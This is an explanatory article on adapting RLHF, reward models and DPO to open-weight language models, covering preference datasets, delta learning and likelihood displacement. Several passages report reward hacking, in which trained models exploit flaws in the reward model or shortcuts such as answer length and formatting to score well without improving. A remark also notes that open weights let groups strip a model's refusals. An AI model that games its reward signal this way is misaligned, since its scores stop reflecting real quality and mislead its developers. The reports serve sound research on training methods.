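# Adapting RLHF and Preference Optimisation to Open-Weight Language Models

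## What RLHF is and what changes when the weights are open

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements about which of its outputs are better. It suits tasks where people can recognise a good result but cannot write a formula for it. Researchers used it on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017 and on language models from 2019, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT in 2022. Companies with paid labellers and large computing budgets did much of the early RLHF work on language models. Since 2023, developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, have reproduced the method with cheaper components.

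### From base model to assistant

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). It assigns probabilities to possible next tokens and generates a passage by repeatedly predicting the next one. Training on trillions of tokens from the web, books and code produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made from the same base model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. The difference comes from post-training, which is all the training that follows the base model.

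Later work starts from the InstructGPT recipe. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, into an assistant in three steps.

Ouyang and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, to write the examples. The prompts, about 13,000 of them, came from the contractors and from customers trying out earlier versions of the model. As in base-model training, the model learns to predict the next token, but each training text is now a request followed by a good answer. They trained on this data for sixteen passes. Validation loss showed overfitting after the first pass, but further passes still raised people's ratings of the model's answers.

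Imitation trains a model only on good answers, token by token, so it gets no examples of what to avoid. The second step of RLHF supplies these examples by collecting comparisons between better and worse answers.

### The reward model and the Bradley–Terry formula

A reward model is a model trained on preferences to score answers. For about 33,000 prompts, OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six preference pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since the 1950s to rate competitors from the results of their matches, connects such pairs to scores:

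P(A beats B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

x is the prompt, A and B are two answers to it, and r(x, A) is the score that the reward model gives to answer A. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. P is the probability that a labeller prefers A.

*An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) uses the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old". One answer talks about people who built a special rocket, the other about the culmination of the Apollo program. Suppose the reward model scores the rocket answer 1.5 and the Apollo answer 0.5. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 in 100 labellers would choose the rocket answer. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores would not change the prediction. Training adjusts the scores to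 make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The loss on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the labeller's choice. Here it is 0.31 if the labeller picked the rocket answer and 1.31 if the labeller picked the Apollo answer.

People often disagree about which answer is better. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of some groups of labellers. The models predicted those labellers' choices with 72% accuracy and the choices of held-out groups with 70%. So the scores carry over to new people fairly well, but they are a rough guide to quality, and the third step has to allow for that.

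### Optimising against the score

In the last step the model writes its own answers and the reward model grades them. This needs prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT) and no further human labels. The model in training is now called the policy. OpenAI trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples answers from the current policy and shifts it, in small capped steps, towards those that score better than expected. A separate value model supplies the expectation. The quantity that training tries to make as large as possible is:

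J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The policy π is a probability distribution over answers, x is a prompt drawn from the dataset, and y is an answer sampled from the policy. E is the average over prompts and answers, and r is the reward model's score. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the SFT model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own answers, and it is zero when the two distributions match. The developer sets β, which controls how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

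Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, which the reference model gives equally often and the reward model scores 1 and 0, and that β is 0.5. An unchanged policy has an objective value of 0.5. A policy that always gives the better answer has a reward of 1, but subtracting β times its divergence of 0.69 leaves 0.65. The best policy gives the better answer 88% of the time, for a value of 0.72. If β is 2, the best policy gives it only 62% of the time.

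The penalty is needed because the score is only a proxy for quality. Training too hard against an imperfect reward model produces answers that score well without being better, which researchers call reward hacking. RLHF also made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 at some reading-comprehension and translation tests, and strengthening the penalty by raising β did not fully fix this. Mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning worked better, though some of the losses remained.

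Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, trained with all three steps, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. These figures combine the effects of imitation and preference training. InstructGPT won about 73% of comparisons against a 175B model trained with SFT only, which is a better estimate of what the reward model and PPO added. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. The final training run used less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

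Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a later method, keeps the third step but replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether the answer is right, for instance by running tests on code. It needs no preference data, but it works only for tasks where such a check exists.

### Open-weight and fully open models

Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes models released as weights alone from those released with their training data and code. He calls the latter open source, but "fully open" is less ambiguous. Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (July 2026) and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 (August 2026) are open-weight. The fully open group is smaller and includes Ai2's Olmo, Hugging Face's SmolLM, Marin and Switzerland's Apertus. CSCS (2026), the Swiss national supercomputing centre, announced Apertus 1.5 on 24 July. NVIDIA's Nemotron falls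 between the two groups because NVIDIA releases much, but not all, of its training data.

Licence terms also vary between models. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which allows nearly any use, while Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement once revenue exceeds $20 million. Lambert notes that courts have yet to test many of these terms.

Fully open models used to be considerably weaker than models with only open weights, but the gap has narrowed. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) compared their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Olmo 3.1 Think, with the open-weight Qwen 3 of the same size. Olmo scored higher on the 2025 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition (78.1 against 70.9), but lower on GPQA, a test of hard science questions (57.5 against 67.3). Both models are now behind the best open-weight systems, which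 are far larger.

### What did not transfer from the closed laboratories

OpenAI published the formulas above but kept the comparisons and the reward model it had fitted to them. It also took most of its prompts from paying customers, which academic groups don't have. Lambert estimates that the data budgets open groups could not afford were between $100,000 and $1 million. He also recalls that many people in 2023 thought instruction tuning (SFT) was "enough for alignment", and that this belief lasted longest among groups without the money to try anything else. Lambert built several of the open models in this history, so he is hardly a neutral source, but the InstructGPT comparison with SFT also suggests that SFT alone was not enough.

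Reinforcement learning at scale was hard even for its inventors. Ouyang and colleagues used reward models of only 6 billion parameters, both to save computation and because training 175-billion-parameter ones could be unstable. Open groups have since learned to run the algorithms. According to Lambert, Ai2's reinforcement learning run for Olmo 3.1 lasted about 28 days on 224 GPUs, and the scores were still rising when the team had to stop. The run used about 150,000 GPU-hours, close to what DeepSeek used for the same stage of R1, released almost a year earlier.

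Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, warns that complete post-training at the frontier is "rapidly becoming less accessible" because of the resources it takes. He cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computation in early 2024 to 55% at the end of 2026. The estimate comes from outside the companies, but if it is even roughly right, a final stage that took little computation in 2022 now takes the most. Organisation is also a constraint. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a podcast conversation with a colleague from Ai2, Lambert says that Olmo 3 was already pushing against the limits of what the institute could organise, and that its recipe stayed simple largely because of the size of the team.

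Control over deployment does not carry over to open-weight models. InstructGPT usually did what users asked, even when that could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did. OpenAI could tolerate this partly because customers reached the model through its servers. According to Ouyang and colleagues, this arrangement lets a company restrict uses, monitor for abuse, cut off abusers and limit the rate of requests, but it also reduces transparency and gives the company more power. These controls do not apply to someone who runs a downloaded copy on their own machine. Any protection in an open-weight model must therefore be in its weights, and users can remove it with further training.

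### What openness adds

In exchange, outsiders can examine each stage of training separately. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked language models whether a person or an AI had written a set of German texts. Simple classifiers using the models' internal states distinguished the two well, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training made those answers worse on average. Laubrock could trace the decline to SFT, before any preference training, because the developers of two of the models had released a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, after each stage. When the models judged whether negated statements were true, post-training instead corrected answers that several base models got wrong. The German texts are not public, so other researchers can fully repeat only the work on negation.

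Unless a company publishes its base model's training data, outsiders cannot rule out that the model was trained on the test questions. Ettinger and colleagues point to cases where such contamination made spurious rewards work as well as true ones, which would make almost any training method look good. They therefore released a set of problems for experiments that apply reinforcement learning directly to their base model, after removing overlaps with the model's earlier training data.

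Open weights also let developers replace labellers cheaply by using a strong model to generate training examples. Lambert says in the conversation on Interconnects that the SFT data for Olmo 3 consists largely of outputs from Qwen and DeepSeek models. This saves a lot of money, but it limits what "fully open" can mean, because anyone can read the examples but not the unreleased data that the Qwen and DeepSeek models were trained on.

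Open weights also let anyone change the model. A better post-training recipe can improve an old base model considerably. Lambert reports that Ai2 raised the average benchmark score of OLMoE, a small, fully open model, from 35 to 48 by redoing little besides the post-training. People can also change whose preferences a model reflects. InstructGPT reflected those of some 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. Ouyang and colleagues argued that no model can suit everyone at once, and that one way forward is to build models that different groups can fine-tune to their own values. Open weights let any group do this without permission, including groups that want to remove the model's refusals.

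### Timeline

OpenAI described InstructGPT in March 2022, and its sequence of SFT, reward model and PPO was the standard for more than a year. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, appeared in May 2023. It produced no influential models until developers found that it needed a lower learning rate, which led to Zephyr β in October and Tülu 2 in November. A year later, Ai2's Tülu 3 used SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, an order many open projects have followed since. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a fully open model family to which Ai2 applied this order almost immediately. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning central to post-training, and DPO began to disappear from the leading training recipes, though Olmo 3 kept it. Since the start of 2026, several developers have trained separate specialist models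 in fields such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into a single model. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash was the first of these, followed by DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra.

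## Where open projects get their preference data

The label is the expensive part of a preference pair, since public logs of chatbot conversations hold more than a million prompts and existing models can write the answers. OpenAI paid contractors to compare answers. Open projects have instead used votes from volunteers, and annotations that a company paid for and released for free. They have also used a stronger model to judge the answers, or skipped judging and assumed that a large model's answer is better than a small one's.

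### Human comparisons

Anthropic's HH-RLHF (2022) and the volunteer project Open Assistant (2023) were among the first general collections of human preferences that anyone could download. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) introduces a replacement and criticises both for simple prompts, loose checks on the labellers and answers from weak models.

HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 pairs of answers. About 46% are for general requests, 22% for code, 20% for requests in 13 languages other than English, and 12% for science and mathematics. Seventeen models wrote the answers, and more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions compared them. Annotators needed a relevant degree to work on science and professional experience to work on code. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-step scale, with "much better" for either answer at the two ends, and wrote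 a sentence or two explaining their choice. They could search the web but not consult a language model. The licence, CC-BY-4.0, allows commercial use as long as the user gives credit.

NVIDIA then kept the three judgements closest to one another and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two steps. Agreement on the remaining pairs was very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). Discarding the disagreements first raises that figure, so it is a poor measure of how often people agree in general. NVIDIA also removed unsafe prompts and answers, which leaves little material for training refusals.

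The labels have biases of their own. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the English pairs and another on the multilingual ones, then tested how well each distinguished correct answers from subtly wrong ones. The English model's accuracy was 84.6% when both answers were concise, but only 59.8% when the wrong answer was longer. The multilingual model's accuracy fell much less, from 84.7% to 78.3%. The difference may come from the annotators rather than the language, because different companies supplied them. Scale AI's annotators labelled the English pairs and mostly gave firm verdicts, while Translated's annotators labelled the multilingual ones and hedged more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may train people differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier.

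Instructions to annotators also matter. NVIDIA asked people judging code to consider comments and style as well as correctness. A reward model trained on the code pairs alone picked the correct program only 54.8% of the time on JudgeBench, a test where guessing gives 50%.

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, collects votes from the public. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both bad". The site then reveals the models' names. LMSYS, a collaboration between several universities, launched it in May 2023 and released 33,000 conversations that July. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) cites an estimate that Meta had spent about $8 million on preference data for Llama 2, none of it public. LMArena (2025), the organisation that later ran the site, released about 140,000 more conversations from April to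 July 2025. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) counts 135,634 votes in this release, covering 53 models and 126 language labels. A catalogue entry, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, lists the licence as CC-BY-4.0. The site had collected more than 3 million votes by spring 2025, so only a small part of them is public.

Arena's prompts come from people who wanted an answer, which is an advantage over commissioned prompts, but nobody screens the voters. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that the data reflect who chooses to use the site and who then votes. According to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), votes are anonymous and carry no demographic information, so voters can be grouped only by the language of their prompts. OpenAI, by contrast, knew who its 40 contractors were.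 Each Arena comparison also has only one vote, so a developer cannot drop outliers as NVIDIA did.

Developers who train on Arena votes may also be optimising for Arena's leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of the site, reported that such training raised performance by 112%. LMArena replied that the experiment used Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts on which a language model grades the answers, and so does not show that a model would rise on the real leaderboard. The objection is fair, but the gain was still large on a test whose prompts come from Arena.

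### Pairs that a language model judges

UltraFeedback, which appeared in October 2023, used GPT-4 in place of human labellers. Several models answer each prompt in a varied set, an LLM judge scores the answers, and the developer pairs the best answer with a worse one. For example, if four answers score 9, 7, 6 and 3, the one that scored 9 becomes the chosen answer and any of the others can be the rejected one. Because the process is automated, a small team can label hundreds of thousands of prompts.

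The judge's errors and biases end up in the data. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 picked the better answer 86.0% of the time on RewardBench, a test for reward models, well below the best reward models trained on human labels. They also cite evidence that GPT-4 favours its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. The 86.0% may overstate GPT-4's accuracy. Later in the paper, Wang and colleagues reject RewardBench as a fair test, partly because GPT-4 had decided which answers counted as correct for some of the prompts.

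Ai2 used this method for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. While building Olmo 3 Instruct, it found that making the rejected answers worse helped more than improving the judge. The 7B model averaged 51.9 on nine benchmarks after SFT, and DPO on the old OLMo 2 pairs raised this to 55.5. Switching to a stronger judge, GPT-4.1, and to newer models for the answers gave 55.4. The developers suspected that the newer models were all so good that the best and worse answers hardly differed. Including answers from weak models in every set raised the average to 56.3, and then always using the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one raised it to 57.4.

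### Delta learning

A developer may not need a judge to label preference pairs if the gap in quality between the two answers matters most. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes building each pair from two models of different strength and always treating the stronger model's answer as chosen and the weaker model's as rejected. The paper reports that preference training on such pairs can work even when the chosen answers are weak.

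Ai2 tried this on Olmo 3 Think, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. The UltraFeedback method needs a varied pool of models, and few developers release models whose reasoning is readable. Ai2 therefore used two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer, and Qwen3-0.6B, about a fiftieth of the size, wrote every rejected one. On ten benchmarks, the large model averaged 83.2 and the small one 35.1. Ai2 started from a 7B development model that had already been through SFT. It gave one copy more SFT on the chosen answers alone and trained another with DPO on the pairs.

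| Benchmark | Starting model | More SFT on chosen answers | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| BigBench-Hard (reasoning) | 83.9 | 80.2 | 82.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 45.1 | 40.2 | 48.4 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 56.5 | 49.8 | 60.9 |
| AGI Eval (school and professional exams) | 76.4 | 73.9 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 |
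| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 71.0 | 61.0 | 75.7 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 88.1 | 83.4 | 91.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| **Average** | **70.3** | **64.5** | **72.9** |

SFT on the chosen answers lowered all ten scores. DPO raised seven of them, with the largest gains in mathematics and code. It lowered the other three, with the largest loss in following precise instructions.

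SFT on Qwen3-32B's answers made the 7B model worse, even though Qwen3-32B beats the starting model on all ten benchmarks. Ai2 guesses that this happened because the answers were worse than the examples the 7B model had already learned from, which included code that had passed tests and answers from the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

A simplified calculation shows how a contrast can still help. Take some feature of an answer, such as a careful check of the result, and treat the logarithm of an answer's probability as a weighted sum of its features, minus a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. One small training step then changes the weight on that feature in proportion to:

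SFT: p_chosen − p_model

Preference pair: p_chosen − p_rejected

Here p_chosen and p_rejected are the shares of chosen and rejected answers that have the feature, and p_model is the share of the model's own answers that have it. Suppose 70% of the model's answers include a check of the result, compared with 60% of the chosen answers and 30% of the rejected ones. SFT on the chosen answers pulls the model's rate down towards 60%. Training on the pairs pushes it up, even though it is already higher than both, because the chosen answers include a check more often than the rejected ones.

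The same calculation suggests why this kind of training can go too far. SFT stops changing the model once it matches the examples, but training on the pairs keeps changing it after that. DPO has built-in limits, which the next section explains, yet Ai2 still found that more data eventually hurt. Scores on ZebraLogic and on AlpacaEval, a chat test, stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on AIME 2024 were still rising. Ai2 therefore tried several dataset sizes and kept the best.

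Some of the 8.4-point difference between the two copies could come from the algorithm rather than the contrast, because DPO holds the model close to its starting point and plain SFT does not. The experiment also does not test the bolder claim that weak chosen answers are enough, because the chosen answers came from a stronger model than the one being trained.

### When one model writes every chosen answer

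Pairs push on every feature that differs between the two models, and many of these have nothing to do with quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how much a single irrelevant feature can give away. Suppose that the larger model uses bullet points in a share p_c of its answers and the smaller one in a share p_r. Someone who sees only the bullet points, and guesses at random when they don't settle the matter, identifies the chosen answer with accuracy:

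Acc = ½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the other in 30%, the accuracy is 75%. If both use them equally often, the accuracy is 50%, which is what a developer wants. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because the gap stays the same. Splitting the data by subject can make things worse. If the large model uses a format more often than the other model in mathematics but less often in code, the two gaps may cancel out overall, but a model in training can exploit each one separately.

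In one OLMo 2 preference dataset, many models answered the prompts and a judge ranked their answers. Curci and colleagues kept the prompts but had one fixed pair of models write new answers. They did this with five pairs from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. Training on the fixed pairs' answers gave much smaller gains than training on the original data. On OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model for which Ai2 had designed the dataset, the original answers raised the average score by 4.80 points, while the fixed pairs' answers lowered it by 0.14 points on average.

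The models trained on fixed pairs became about 27% better at telling chosen answers from rejected ones, according to Curci and colleagues, but their own answers did not improve, which looks like reward hacking. Length was one likely shortcut, since Qwen3-4B wrote a longer answer than Qwen3-0.6B 82% of the time, whereas chosen answers were longer in only 55% of the original pairs. The OLMo 2 pairs had no such length gap and still gave poor results, so Curci and colleagues looked at formatting. They gave a simple classifier eleven features of answers to school mathematics problems, such as bold text and the symbols that mark a final answer. The classifier scored 83% for one OLMo 2 pair and 100% for another pair, picked as an extreme case, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation.

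If the problem is that only two models write the answers, adding more models should help even without a judge. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score and took each chosen answer from a higher tier than the rejected one. The table shows the change in the average score across seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Model in training | Original data (many models and a judge) | One fixed pair (average of five) | Nine models, no judge |
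|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B-it | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

The nine-model mix closed between a sixth and two fifths of the gap for three models and none of it for Mistral. Most of the improvement was in following precise instructions. So variety helps, but a judge that compares the answers seems to add more. The evidence for the mechanism is indirect, because Curci and colleagues never removed the formatting differences to see whether the scores recovered. The mix also changed how far apart in quality the two answers were.

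These results are hard to reconcile with Ai2's. For Olmo 3 Instruct, pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B gave an average of 57.6, compared with 55.5 from OLMo 2's judged data. Curci and colleagues tried the same two models and gained almost nothing. Ai2 was training a more capable model on other prompts, and picked the dataset size that worked best. Curci and colleagues trained every model for 1,000 steps of 128 pairs, and some of Ai2's benchmark scores fell with less data than that. They also found that fixed pairs needed much lower learning rates than judged data and that the usual rates could make a model worse, so delta learning may be easier to get wrong. Both groups found that variety helps. When Ai2 combined its delta-learning pairs with judged ones, the average rose to 60.4, its best result.

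### Human and AI labels compared

Wang and colleagues offer the best recent case for human labels. They trained reward models from the same starting model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, on several public datasets and used JudgeBench to measure how well each recognised correct answers. The model trained on the English part of HelpSteer3, which is human-labelled, scored 73.7%. Those trained on Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference, which combine human and AI labels, scored 64.9% and 66.9%. The model trained on HelpSteer2, an older NVIDIA set of just 9,125 human-labelled pairs, scored 68.6%.

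The headline figures come from the subsets that did best on each test, and the margin is smaller with all of HelpSteer3. The score was then 68.9%, hardly better than with HelpSteer2, which is less than a quarter of the size. The datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so the labeller is only one possible reason for the gap. Wang and colleagues add that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025 despite having the strongest models. This suggests that the companies value human judgement, but it doesn't show how much.

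Ai2, by contrast, used preference data without human preference labels to raise Olmo 3 Instruct from 51.9 to 60.4 on benchmarks that mostly test mathematics, code and knowledge, where a stronger model is usually right. They are a weaker measure of whether a story is engaging or Korean prose sounds natural. Neither NVIDIA nor Ai2 ran a direct test, which would have people and an LLM judge label the same pairs and then train a model on each set of labels. Until someone does, it is reasonable to use AI labels for general capability and pay people to label data where taste or specialist knowledge matters.

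### Filtering and decontamination

Raw preference pairs need cleaning whatever their source. Ai2 removed chosen answers that mention another developer's model, since Olmo might otherwise learn to identify itself as Qwen. It also removed requests the model could not fulfil, such as those for images. It did not filter the rejected answers, reasoning that mistakes in them can provide a useful contrast.

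Ai2 had to control length separately, because both LLM judges and delta learning favour long answers. In a fifth of its delta-learning pairs, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one, and the figure for judged pairs was similar. For ordinary chat and longer conversations, Ai2 kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by 100 tokens or less. This lowered mathematics scores somewhat, but people trying out the models almost always preferred the shorter answers.

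Decontamination removes training prompts that overlap with test questions. Ai2 split each test question into overlapping runs of eight tokens and discarded any training example that contained at least half of that question's runs. Stock phrases and strings of mathematical symbols caused false matches, so Ai2 added exceptions for them. This matching catches copies but can miss a paraphrase or a translation. It also cannot detect whether Qwen3-32B, which generated the chosen answers, had been trained on the test questions.

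### Dependence on stronger models

Most of these methods need a model that someone else built, and its owner may set conditions on its use. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI's terms of use can restrict commercial use of data labelled by GPT-4. To avoid this problem, NVIDIA chose answer models whose licences allow commercial use, signed an agreement with Mistral to cover two more, and replaced ChatGPT's earlier turns in the conversations with text from the permitted models. Ai2 filtered out sources with non-commercial or unclear licences, but still used GPT-4.1 to judge some of its pairs and GPT-4o to write some of the chosen answers.

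The practical dependence is harder to avoid. Ai2 could build Olmo 3 Think's preference data because Alibaba released a strong model together with its reasoning. If Alibaba stopped releasing such models, Ai2 could keep the old pairs but might struggle to make better ones for a stronger Olmo. A teacher model can also pass on habits that nobody selected for, including sycophancy, which a later section discusses.

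### The shortage of public data

Developers can manufacture preference pairs from almost any prompt, but data for reinforcement learning on longer tasks are much scarcer. Hall (2026), who works on the fully open model project Marin, writes in *There is no posttraining data commons*, "Pretraining consumes documents, while posttraining consumes tasks." Developers could train base models on decades of web pages, encyclopaedias and code that people had published for other reasons. A task needs an environment that resets to the same state for each attempt, a clear goal, tools to act with and a grader that checks the result. People rarely record all of these when they work.

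Even in software, most of the raw material is unusable. Hall describes how SWE-bench, a test of whether models can fix real bugs, began with about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 Python projects. Only 11,407 had both a description of the problem and a test to grade the solution. Most of these no longer ran, which left 2,294 tasks. Experienced programmers reviewed 1,699 of them for OpenAI and found serious faults, such as vague instructions or unfair tests, in more than two thirds.

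Feuer (2026) writes in *Post-Training in the Open* that other new laboratories get round the shortage by buying private datasets from brokers, while Marin, which is funded by a non-profit, works in public. In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, Lambert (2026) likewise lists open environments for reinforcement learning among the field's most neglected research questions. Feuer estimates that Marin's latest model, Snowball, is nine to fifteen months behind open-weight models of similar size. Data may not be the main reason, because Snowball does about as well as the best of them when he adjusts for the computation used in training, though he warns that the method for such comparisons is still immature.

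## Training directly on preference pairs with DPO and its variants

After collecting preference pairs, a developer following the InstructGPT recipe fits a reward model and then runs PPO against it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces both steps with a single loss that fits the policy to the pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived this loss in *Direct Preference Optimization* from the same objective that PPO maximises.

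### Deriving the loss

For a single prompt x, with the KL divergence written out, the RLHF objective is:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Because r equals β · log e^(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · E[ log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ]

This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and a version of the reference model that gives more weight to high-reward answers. The only obstacle is that the reweighted probabilities do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z(x), turns them into a proper distribution:

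π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective then becomes β · log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* ). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π*. The earlier example had two equally likely answers with scores of 1 and 0, and a β of 0.5. The answers' weights are 0.5 · e² ≈ 3.69 and 0.5, so the better answer has probability 3.69 / 4.19 ≈ 88%, as given there.

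For a language model this formula is of little direct use, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round and solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The term with Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. With A as the chosen answer and B as the rejected one:

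P(A beats B) = σ( β · log( π*(A|x) / π_ref(A|x) ) − β · log( π*(B|x) / π_ref(B|x) ) )

The right-hand side now contains only probabilities that language models can calculate. DPO puts the policy in training, π, in place of the unknown π*, and makes the labellers' choices as probable as possible, just as reward-model training does. Let a be the log-ratio of the chosen answer, log( π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x) ), and b the same quantity for the rejected answer. The loss on one pair is:

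L = −log σ( β(a − b) )

The log-ratio is positive if training has made an answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the model doesn't need to generate text during training. Lambert writes the whole loss in four lines of code in *Lecture 6*.

Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, the substitution loses no generality, because every reward function has a policy that represents it, up to a shift that is the same for all answers to a prompt and so changes no preference. DPO and PPO may still produce different models, because the RLHF objective averages over the policy's own answers, while DPO uses only the answers in the dataset.

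### A worked example

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 1 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 3. The chosen answer is now 2.7 times as likely as before, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. The log-ratios are a = 1 and b = −3, so the margin β(a − b) is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The model's preference probability is σ(0.4), about 0.60, and the loss is about 0.51. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are 0, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69.

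Each training step pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down, with a strength proportional to:

β · σ( −β(a − b) )

The sigmoid part is 0.5 at the start, 0.40 at a margin of 0.4 and 0.02 at a margin of 4. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore have little further influence. The simple contrast in the previous section lacked this built-in limit. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weighting could make the model degenerate.

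### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

Now suppose the log-ratios are −2 and −6. The gap is still 4, so the margin, the preference probability and the loss are the same as before, and a developer who watches only the loss cannot tell the two cases apart. But the chosen answer is now about 1/7 as likely as it was at the start, and the rejected answer is about 1/400 as likely.

The probability of the chosen answer can fall during DPO training even though every step pushes it up. The same step pushes the rejected answer down using the same weights, and two answers to one prompt often share much of their wording, so lowering one can also lower the other. Lambert shows a DPO run on a 1B Olmo model in which the gap between chosen and rejected answers widens while the log-probability of the chosen answers gradually falls. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same fall on held-out test pairs,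 so it isn't confined to the training examples.

When both answers in a pair lose probability, other answers must gain it, because probabilities add up to 1. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this fall "likelihood displacement". It is benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In one example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely. Catastrophic displacement can occur even when the training data consist of a single prompt with one-token answers.

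Developers can track the probability of the chosen answers separately from the loss. If it falls, they can raise it again by adding a small SFT loss on those answers, as Meta did for Llama 3 in 2024. A drop is not always a problem, because the model may already write better answers than the chosen ones in its dataset.

### Zephyr, Tülu 2 and the variants that followed

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Lambert recalls that many groups were then struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and that most models described as aligned had only been through SFT. That changed with Zephyr β, which Hugging Face trained from Mistral's 7B base model with UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels. Ai2 then used the same kind of data to train Tülu 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters. Neither project had to hire labellers or run reinforcement learning, and DPO became the usual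 choice for open models.

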